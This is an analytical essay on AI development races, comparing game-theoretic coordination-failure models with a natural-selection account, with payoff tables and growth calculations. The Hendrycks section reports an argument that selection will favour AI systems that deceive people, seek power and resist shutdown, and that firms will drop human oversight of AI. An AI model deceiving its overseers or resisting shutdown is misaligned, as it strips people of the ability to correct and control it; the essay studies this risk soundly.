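# AI races as coordination failure and as natural selection: which account predicts better and which points to remedies

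## What an AI race is, and two ways to explain one

An AI race is a competition in which AI developers or states gain by being first or ahead, and in which taking care slows them down. Taking care includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft and checking that it behaves as its makers intend. This work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could use for its next model. Developers now release models quickly. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, by a Nikkei count that NDTV cites in *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*, and the big American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI) launched or updated at least ten.

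Many of the people who run these companies say they would rather go slower. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Ten days later his company released a new model, as the blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

This gap between what developers say and what they do has two common explanations. The incentive explanation is that each developer moves fast because that serves it best, given what its rivals do or may do, even though all of them would prefer a slower race. The selection explanation is that less careful developers grow at the expense of more careful ones, so the field as a whole becomes less careful regardless of what anyone in it intends.

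### One launch, explained twice

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Google's annual developer conference was due to open the next day, and Fortune (2024) expected Google to make AI announcements there. OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the team felt pressured to rush through new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Invitations to the launch party had gone out before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs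 for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

The link to Google is more contested than the short week. It comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. The family alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the deadline up to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to red-team the model (deliberately attack it to find faults), according to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint. These are a plaintiff's claims, but we can suppose they are true in order to compare the explanations.

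The incentive explanation starts from what OpenAI's leaders expected of Google. Launching early looked better to them than testing for another month, whether Google was about to show a strong product that would overshadow a later launch or had nothing ready to compete with theirs. Google's leaders could reason the same way about OpenAI. On this explanation, the test week was short because of what OpenAI's leaders expected Google to do and how much money and standing were at stake. If either had been different, the same executives might have waited.

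The selection explanation requires no forecast. Several developers might have different habits about how long to test, for any reason, such as a founder's temperament or an accident of staffing. A developer that tests for a week releases more often than one that tests for six months, so it draws more users and investment, which let it hire engineers and buy chips. After a few rounds, most of the models in use come from developers with short tests, though nobody has changed their mind. The explanation depends on whether OpenAI grew because of choices like the one Altman made in May 2024, not on why he made it.

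Customers can switch fast enough for the selection explanation to work. Google released a model called Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Eleven days later, users of OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers pay for access to several hundred models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. A month earlier, Google had received only about a quarter of their combined spending on the two companies' models. Zonebourse, which reported the figures in *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026), adds that Neon cost 25% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic still received 55% of large firms' spending on API access to models, against 9% for Google. The OpenRouter figures are evidence that spending moves to a newer and cheaper product within weeks, but not that it moves away from more careful developers, which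 the selection explanation also requires.

### The two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes the incentive explanation precise. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is to one actor, by that actor's own values. It can include profit, pride or the fear of causing a disaster. In the tables below, two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful (spending time on safety) and being fast (saving that time). Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, but only their ranking affects which choices are stable.

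The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Being fast is therefore A's dominant strategy, one that is best for an actor whatever the others do. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for B, and both go fast and get 1 each. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Both developers would have preferred to be careful and get 3 each, but either could then gain 2 by switching to fast.

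The second table is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice: both careful, with 4 each, and both fast, with 2 each. Two developers can stay in the worse equilibrium for years, even though both are willing to be careful, because each is afraid of being the only one.

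In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on p, the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 4p to A on average, and going fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so A should be careful if p is higher and go fast if it is lower. If each developer is careful with a probability of exactly 2/3, neither can gain by changing, so this is a third equilibrium, but a slight shift in either one's expectations leads both away from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful is worth 3p and going fast is worth 1 + 4p. Going fast is better by 1 + p, so the more A trusts B to be careful, the more A gains by going fast.

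Whether the GPT-4o launch fits the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on what OpenAI would have done if Google had called off its conference and promised to wait. In a stag hunt, OpenAI would have used the time for tests, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would have launched anyway and enjoyed the lead. Developers' public statements rarely settle this. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a developer would say so in either game, since in both of them developers do better if they are all careful than if they are all fast.

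The tables have more trouble explaining a developer that slows down alone, because being careful alone is the worst outcome in both. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is a long time when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, a comparison that Mathur takes from Amodei in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also held back the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei spoke of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Perhaps Anthropic's payoffs differ from those in the tables because it puts a high value on safety or on a reputation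 for it, perhaps it expected rivals to follow, or perhaps it lost little by the delay. Tech Trenches leans toward the last explanation because nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, the products on sale came out as usual, and the shares rose about 7% on the day of the news, although index funds had to buy the stock that same day. The tables also allow only two choices, and a short delay may fall between them.

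### From two developers to many

When the same structure involves more than two actors, it can be called a collective action problem. All members of a group would gain if they all took on some burden, but each has a reason not to. Long safety tests can create this problem because the developer that runs them bears all the expense and delay, while much of the benefit (fewer accidents, more public trust in AI) goes to others.

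In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard step by step because each responds to the last one's cut. OpenAI's test periods look like one side of such a race. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with new models by 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. To complete the pattern, Google or Meta would have to shorten its own tests in response, and OpenAI would then have to cut again. City AM describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of those two companies and Elon Musk's xAI, but gives no test periods for these rivals. OpenAI said it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly finished models, so some of the drop may be due to efficiency.

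In a multipolar trap, many competitors must each give up something they value to keep their place. Ruby and Ravid's wiki entry *Moloch*, named after an essay by Scott Alexander, gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their peers do. They all end up with less time for research and no more grant money. A scientist who refuses to join in soon loses their place to one who does, and if they all promised to limit the hours they spend on applications, each would have a reason to break the promise.

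That example involves two processes. Scientists who see their peers writing longer applications respond to incentives by writing longer ones too. Scientists who refuse lose their posts to others who will, which changes the profession even if no individual scientist changes. The wiki entry calls the whole situation a bad Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium leaves out the replacement of one scientist by another, which is a kind of selection.

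### What selection needs, and what it could act on

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, none of which refers to genes: variation (members of the population differ), inheritance (their successors or copies tend to keep the differences), and differential success (some variants leave more successors or copies because of those differences). Applying this scheme outside biology is called generalized Darwinism, and AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* applies it to AI.

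The process stops if any of the conditions is missing. If a law made every developer test for six months, there would be no variation in test periods to select from. If each new chief executive set the period afresh, we could not predict next year's test periods from this year's winners. And if customers and investors did not care who released first, shorter tests would not help a developer grow.

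Success in this sense differs from payoff. If Anthropic's managers are content to give up growth for safety, the careful course has the higher payoff for them, but the company may still lose ground to its rivals.

Anyone who explains an AI race by selection also has to say what is being selected. Companies are the obvious candidate. They differ in how they test, they keep habits from one year to the next, and their shares of revenue and talent grow or shrink, so a company can lose out without going out of business. But only a handful of companies are at the front, so one good product or one bad quarter could outweigh any effect of how carefully they test.

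Working practices may fit the selection account better, because companies can copy them from each other within months. Amodei describes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Amodei is an interested party, names no specific practice, and reports interest rather than adoption. Still, the mechanism is sound in principle, because selection doesn't inherently favor carelessness, and careful practices can spread where talented people or customers reward them.

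States are a poor population for natural selection to act on because they are few and long-lived. For selection to work, countries would have to rise and fall because of their AI policies, which would probably take longer than the race has lasted so far. When Donald Trump tells American developers that they cannot slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", as NDTV reports, he is reasoning about what China will do, and the incentive explanation covers that kind of reasoning.

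That leaves the AI models themselves. Dan Hendrycks bases the best-known argument for the selection explanation on them. Models differ from one another. According to the AI Safety Book, later models keep some traits of earlier ones, through training or direct copying, and people more often copy the models that seem more useful. Models can also inherit traits through distillation, in which developers use a large model as a "teacher" to train a smaller one.

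These candidate populations need not change in the same direction. A careful practice could spread from company to company in the same year that customers leave the most careful company. So the claim that "competition selects the careless" is incomplete until someone specifies the population.

### Two tests

Both explanations easily fit the GPT-4o launch in hindsight. Telling them apart requires a harder standard, and two matter in practice: how well each account predicts events and how well it points to remedies.

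The two explanations predict different behavior from a careful developer whose rival is about to release. If the incentive explanation is right, the developer should shorten its own tests once it learns the rival's date, before it has lost any customers. In a stag hunt, it should lengthen them again once it has good grounds to believe that the rival will wait. If the selection explanation is right, the developer should keep its habits and fall behind, and the average level of care should fall because other developers take the lead. An observer can therefore check whether care declines within the same companies or through a change in which companies lead. This distinction is less clear where developers copy whichever rival is growing fastest, because copying is both a choice and a way for a practice to spread.

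The other test is how well each explanation identifies what to change. If incentives are the cause, the remedy is to change developers' payoffs, through penalties for going fast, or their expectations, through proof that rivals are keeping to an agreement. In a stag hunt, proof may be enough. If selection is the cause, an agreement among today's leaders does little good so long as a newcomer who never signed it can outgrow them, so the remedy is to change what makes a developer grow. An explanation could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, the selection account might correctly predict that developers will slowly become less careful, but give a regulator nothing to act on before the decline is over.

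## The case that AI races are coordination failures

Incentives can cause a race even when no one is reckless or ignorant. The heads of two developers may agree with the same research on the dangers of AI and both want another six months for testing, yet still release early because each fears coming second. The result is a coordination failure, an outcome both like less than one they could have reached by acting together.

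Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued this case for companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. A company that was certain to be first would spend on safety for as long as customers, courts and regulators rewarded it. Competition makes speed more valuable, so the company moves money and staff from safety to development. The others follow in a race to the bottom, and once they have all cut safety by the same amount, they are in the same order as before but their products are more dangerous.

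Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology. They concede that the argument holds only if moving first is an advantage. In some markets later entrants do better, because they can use the pioneer's research and know more about what customers want.

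### How much danger a race can add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

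A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability µ, the more capability counts compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, that seldom makes up for a lack of capability, but if µ is 0.5, it is always enough to beat a rival that takes full precautions.

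If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or about 0.0067. With an enmity of 1, winning rather than losing is worth s, so the team gains 0.0067s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal at the Nash equilibrium, where s is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

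Each team has an expected payoff of 0.375 in that equilibrium. If both had taken complete precautions, each would still have won half the time, with an expected payoff of 0.5. But if both teams were taking complete precautions, either could cut its own and gain 0.0067 while losing only 0.005, so neither can keep to complete precautions unless something holds the other to them too.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. With n teams, the formulas for these values are as follows.

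| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 1 − µ/(en) | 1 − 1.5/2 = 25% |
| Its own capability | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 1 − 3/6 = 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.02 = 52% |

In the second case, a team with capability x sets its safety at x/2. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level both teams chose when neither knew its own capability. Knowing its capability leads every weaker team to choose less than that, because it has more catching up to do and less to lose by taking risks.

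In the third case, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between the teams. If the stronger team leads by 0.2, the weaker team can win only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. At an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing to the weaker team, so it will do this as long as it keeps any chance of a successful AI. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, so that the weaker team would have to accept certain disaster to win. The leader therefore wins with an 80% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have taken full precautions.

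Changing one value at a time shows what else drives the risk.

| | No one's capability | Own capability | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| µ of 3 instead of 1.5 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity and a greater weight on capability (µ) make the race safer throughout the model. Adding teams makes it more dangerous here, but can make it safer in other cases. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capabilities, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which is less likely when there are more of them.

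The same point explains why public knowledge can be worse than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, whereas when they know everyone's, it takes only one rival close behind the leader, even if both are strong. As µ grows, fields of weak teams become rare much faster than close races do, so at a µ of 3 the risk with public knowledge is twice the risk with private knowledge. At the lower enmity in the table, private knowledge is slightly riskier. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own.

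This is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm an AI race by having developers publish how capable their models are. In a close and hostile race, publication could show the leaders that they risk losing if they take precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams that hide their abilities from one another find it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

### What would let companies cooperate

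Askell and colleagues ask what could get companies out of such an equilibrium. By cooperation they mean that each keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies that do so can still compete on everything else. Using letters for the four payoffs in a two-developer table, a company should be careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful, a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is fast, and d if both are fast. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favor cooperation, and each changes one of these terms:

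- High trust means a higher p.
- Shared upside means a higher a, for instance because customers pay more for safe products.
- Low exposure means a higher b, so that a company loses less if it is careful and its rival is not.
- Low advantage means a lower c, for instance because a court would make a company that cut corners pay for the damage.
- Shared downside means a lower d, so that a race in which everyone is fast is worse for all of them.

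The effect of each condition depends on the game. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer had to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would be careful before it would be careful itself. Raising b from 0 to 1 or lowering d from 2 to 1 reduces that threshold to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes a developer careful. A penalty that cut c from 5 to 2 would turn the game into a stag hunt with a threshold of one half, as would raising a from 3 to 6. But raising b from 0 to 2 would instead produce a game in which each developer is careful if it expects the other to be fast. Askell and colleagues set such games aside as exceptions because more trust makes a company less willing to cooperate in them.

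A company that visibly trusts a rival more gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and the same holds for distrust. Companies that meet repeatedly can also reward a rival's care and retaliate when it cuts back on safety, so payoff tables that model a single choice tend to make cooperation look harder than it is. In AI, however, close competitors have more to gain by defecting, and very rapid progress could leave companies only one round that matters. OpenAI once addressed this incentive among close competitors with a promise, quoted by Askell and colleagues, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

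### Two countries and one prize

In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the prisoner's dilemma to two countries, with the United States and China in mind. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. In their model, exactly one of the countries will develop AGI. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful course and a fast one that takes resources away from reducing risk.

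The first country to develop AGI gets benefit A, and the other gets benefit B from adopting the technology later. If both go fast or both are careful, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing a fast one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country goes fast, both lose c, which accounts for misuse of AGI, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive all these values the same way.

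A country that goes fast while its rival is careful raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If the gain is greater than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is greater, it has the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. Each country's payoffs are then:

| | Both careful | Careful alone | Fast alone | Both fast |
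|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Which row resembles the actual race is disputed, and the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the first. But in both rows, a country that expects its rival to go fast does better by going fast too. This is true however large c is, because once the rival goes fast, both countries bear c either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning in a different model. Economists usually expect investors to wait when a mistake would be very costly, but a catastrophe that strikes winner and loser alike cancels out of each competitor's calculation, so its size alone does not hold them back.

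That conclusion depends on how much risk the second racer adds. Abraham and colleagues assume it adds none, and list this among the simplifications that future work might change. Suppose instead that one fast country lowers each country's payoff by 3, and two fast countries lower it by 6. A country would then do better by being careful, whether its rival is fast (1 against 0) or careful (6 against 5), and the race would disappear. A government's decision to race may therefore depend more on whether it believes its own program adds to the danger when another country is already racing than on how terrible it thinks a disaster would be.

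Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability q that it does not arrive, and both then collect an interim return from the AI they have. If each country picks one course and keeps to it, both can stay careful when

((1 − q)/q) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is the interim return when both are careful and F is the return to a country that is fast while the other is careful. With c at 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C need exceed F by only about 0.11. If it has a 50% chance, C must exceed F by 1. So two countries might cooperate while AGI seems distant and stop when it seems near, even if their views of the prize and the danger stay the same.

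The formula requires a careful country to earn more in the meantime than a fast one, and it is hard to see why it would. The condition is easier to meet if the countries can respond to each other's past choices. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. If AGI is distant enough, neither gains by going fast first, provided that both earn more when both are careful than when both are fast. This threat works only if each can detect the other's cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much emphasis on verification.

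### When a small lead decides the race

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this rule for two states developing a dangerous military technology. It adds a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, which measures how reliably a lead brings victory. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and about 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the Armstrong model.

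More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because when luck can cancel a lead, a state has little reason to give up safety for one. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard and states that learn they are close are less tempted to gamble. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge. The "curse" of information in the Armstrong model is therefore specific to races in which a small lead decides the outcome.

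In the model, both states take less care if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If one state minds a disaster less than the other, the more cautious state also lowers its safety in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do, but they assume this rather than show it for technology races.

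They illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This was a race under private knowledge, in which a state that wrongly thought itself weak took more risk. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival. President Eisenhower, who had been in no hurry, gave the American satellite program new priority, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

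The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, success looked likely, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to show how the model works, roughly one for each situation, so the cases do not test it.

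*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar pattern in an economic model of firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI, once achieved, is more likely to end in doom. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, which is the incentive explanation in its starkest form.

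### What the explanation predicts

If AI races are coordination failures, we would expect participants to often deplore what they are doing. Such statements are common, but they are weak evidence because they are easy to make, and people might also make them in an industry where selection had favored carelessness.

A more demanding prediction is that actors will move when their rivals move, or when they expect their rivals to. The American response to Sputnik fits this prediction, and so does an online experiment with 338 participants. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies over at least five rounds. An unsafe move earned more immediately and advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a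 maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Where the maximum was 90%, two players who always chose safe moves could expect about 59 units each, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose unsafe moves. Many participants still chose unsafe moves.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that the best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. For a participant who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. The analysis was exploratory and came after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and they caution that it does not establish cause and effect.

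The explanation also predicts that actors will change course when their payoffs change, or when they get good assurance about what others will do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how this could happen between a leading state and a trailing one. Each can race toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both race when they think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the prize. As the perceived harm rises, the leader pauses under some conditions while the trailing state races on, and under others either a joint race or a joint pause is stable. If the perceived harm is great enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements and opinion polls that it is rising. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, two of its authors work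 for an institute that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and governments may not share the public's worry.

The evidence for this last prediction is mixed. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead in missiles, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people played unsafe. People and governments seem more ready to speed up when a rival does than to slow down when the reason to hurry is gone.

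### Where the payoffs come from

Critics can object that these modelers make up the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues leave A, B, x and c as letters, and whether their game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the values. Anyone can explain a race after the fact by supposing that the prize was large enough. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, deny that the contest with China is a race, or one worth running. If they are right, A is hardly larger than B and going fast gains little. Roussel and colleagues do tie their 15% risk to surveys of AI researchers, but these surveys measure opinion about something that has never happened.

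The objection is strong against any claim that the AI race is one particular game, but it has less force against claims about whether a change would raise or lower the risk. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues, the pressure to cut safety falls as the difference between winning and losing shrinks. An observer can check this without knowing the exact payoffs, by seeing whether developers take more time when less depends on being first. Other results are more fragile, because more competitors or better information can each raise or lower the risk, depending on values that nobody has measured. A regulator could reasonably act on the first kind of result but should be wary of the second.

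Not knowing the true payoffs also matters less than it might seem, because actors respond to what they believe the payoffs are. Although the Air Force was wrong about Soviet missiles, its beliefs help explain what the United States built. But a model based on beliefs needs evidence of what decision-makers believed at the time, and for AI companies and governments that evidence is mostly secret.

### Who is choosing

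Another objection is that companies and states are not single rational actors. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country decides how fast its developers go, but American companies mostly decide this for themselves. Within OpenAI, the people who wanted to test GPT-4o for longer had different aims from those who set the launch date, so it is unclear whose payoffs belong in the table. Askell and colleagues accept part of this. They assume that companies care only about profit to study a bad case, but they say that they do not find this plausible and warn that describing companies this way can help make it true.

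A defender of the incentive explanation can reply that an organization's behavior can follow incentives even when its members disagree. When a rival sets a release date, people inside the company who want to launch gain influence over those who want to wait, so the company speeds up much as a single decision-maker would. This reply is fair when the balance of influence inside the company is stable. But the Manhattan Project suggests that once an organization has built up staff, budgets and momentum, it can keep going without its original reason for haste.

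The balance can also shift because people leave. In 2024 several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned from leading AI companies and complained that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. After departures like these, a company may choose to move faster even if its rivals have done nothing new and no one who remains has changed their mind. A payoff table can describe the company before and after the departures, but it does not explain the change.

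## The case that AI races are natural selection

A company can become less careful when its cautious researchers leave, even if nobody changes their mind. The selection account describes the same kind of change across a whole industry.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued for this explanation in 2023. He claims that competition among companies and militaries weakens the measures people would otherwise use to keep AI safe, so natural selection determines which systems spread. He also claims that natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior. He calls an AI selfish if its behavior spreads its own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

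### From competition to selection

In Hendrycks's account, companies start giving AI systems more autonomy to make small savings. A company uses an AI system to write advertisements, and its staff check the results. After months without a correction, the checks seem wasteful, so the company drops them. Later it replaces detailed instructions with vague goals and gives the system access to a bank account. A rival that keeps its checks pays more for the same work and becomes less competitive.

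AI systems also differ in ways that affect which ones stay in use and spread. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second may earn more for its owner, who then uses it more widely. People are also more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one their daily operations depend on. Hendrycks thinks such differences could add up quickly, because selection works over generations, and AI systems could pass through many generations in the time it takes to raise a child.

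His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Since the 2010s the leading systems have learned from data instead, and even their makers cannot fully explain what they do. Developers gave up transparency for performance, but not necessarily because of competition. A developer with no rivals might have made the same trade, because the new methods worked so much better.

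Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AI more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they refuse and the enemy goes ahead. They may well accept the risk. The commanders are weighing payoffs and a rival's likely choice, so the example belongs to the incentive explanation. Selection among armies, as among states, would probably be too slow to produce the same result.

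The argument therefore relies on the incentive explanation at the start. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) does too, restating the argument after describing strong pressures to replace people with AI and reduce oversight. It calls an AI's behavior selfish when the AI helps people develop systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because this reduces human control. Under this broad definition, an AI can be selfish simply by doing what a hurried developer asks.

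Selection doesn't require rational actors or forecasts about rivals, and it works even if everyone means well. A fast developer may sincerely believe that a week of tests is enough and still outgrow its more careful rivals. Hendrycks also predicts how the AI systems themselves will behave, which the payoff tables leave out. He expects them to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

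### A market in which nobody changes

A simple calculation shows how selection could work among companies. Suppose careful developers start with sales of 90 that grow 20% a year, while fast developers start with sales of 10 that grow 50% a year. After ten years, the careful developers' sales reach 557 and the fast developers' sales reach 577. The careful developers' share of the market falls from 90% to about 75% after five years and 49% after ten.

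If the careful developers test each model for 26 weeks and the fast ones test for one, the average test period, weighted by sales, has fallen from 23.5 weeks to 13.3, even though no developer has changed its conduct. The careful developers may think they are doing well, since their sales have grown sixfold.

The ratio of careful to fast sales starts at 9 and is multiplied each year by 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. After t years, the careful share is

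9 × 0.8ᵗ / (1 + 9 × 0.8ᵗ)

If we treat growth as the payoff, this is a simple case of the replicator equation, the rule that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. How fast the shares change depends heavily on the gap in growth between strategies. The next table shows this for careful developers that always grow 1.2-fold.

| Yearly growth of fast developers | Careful share after 5 years | Careful share after 10 years | Years until the shares are equal |
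|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 86% | 80% | 27 |
| 1.5-fold | 75% | 49% | 10 |
| 1.8-fold | 54% | 14% | 5 |
| 2.4-fold | 22% | 1% | 3 |

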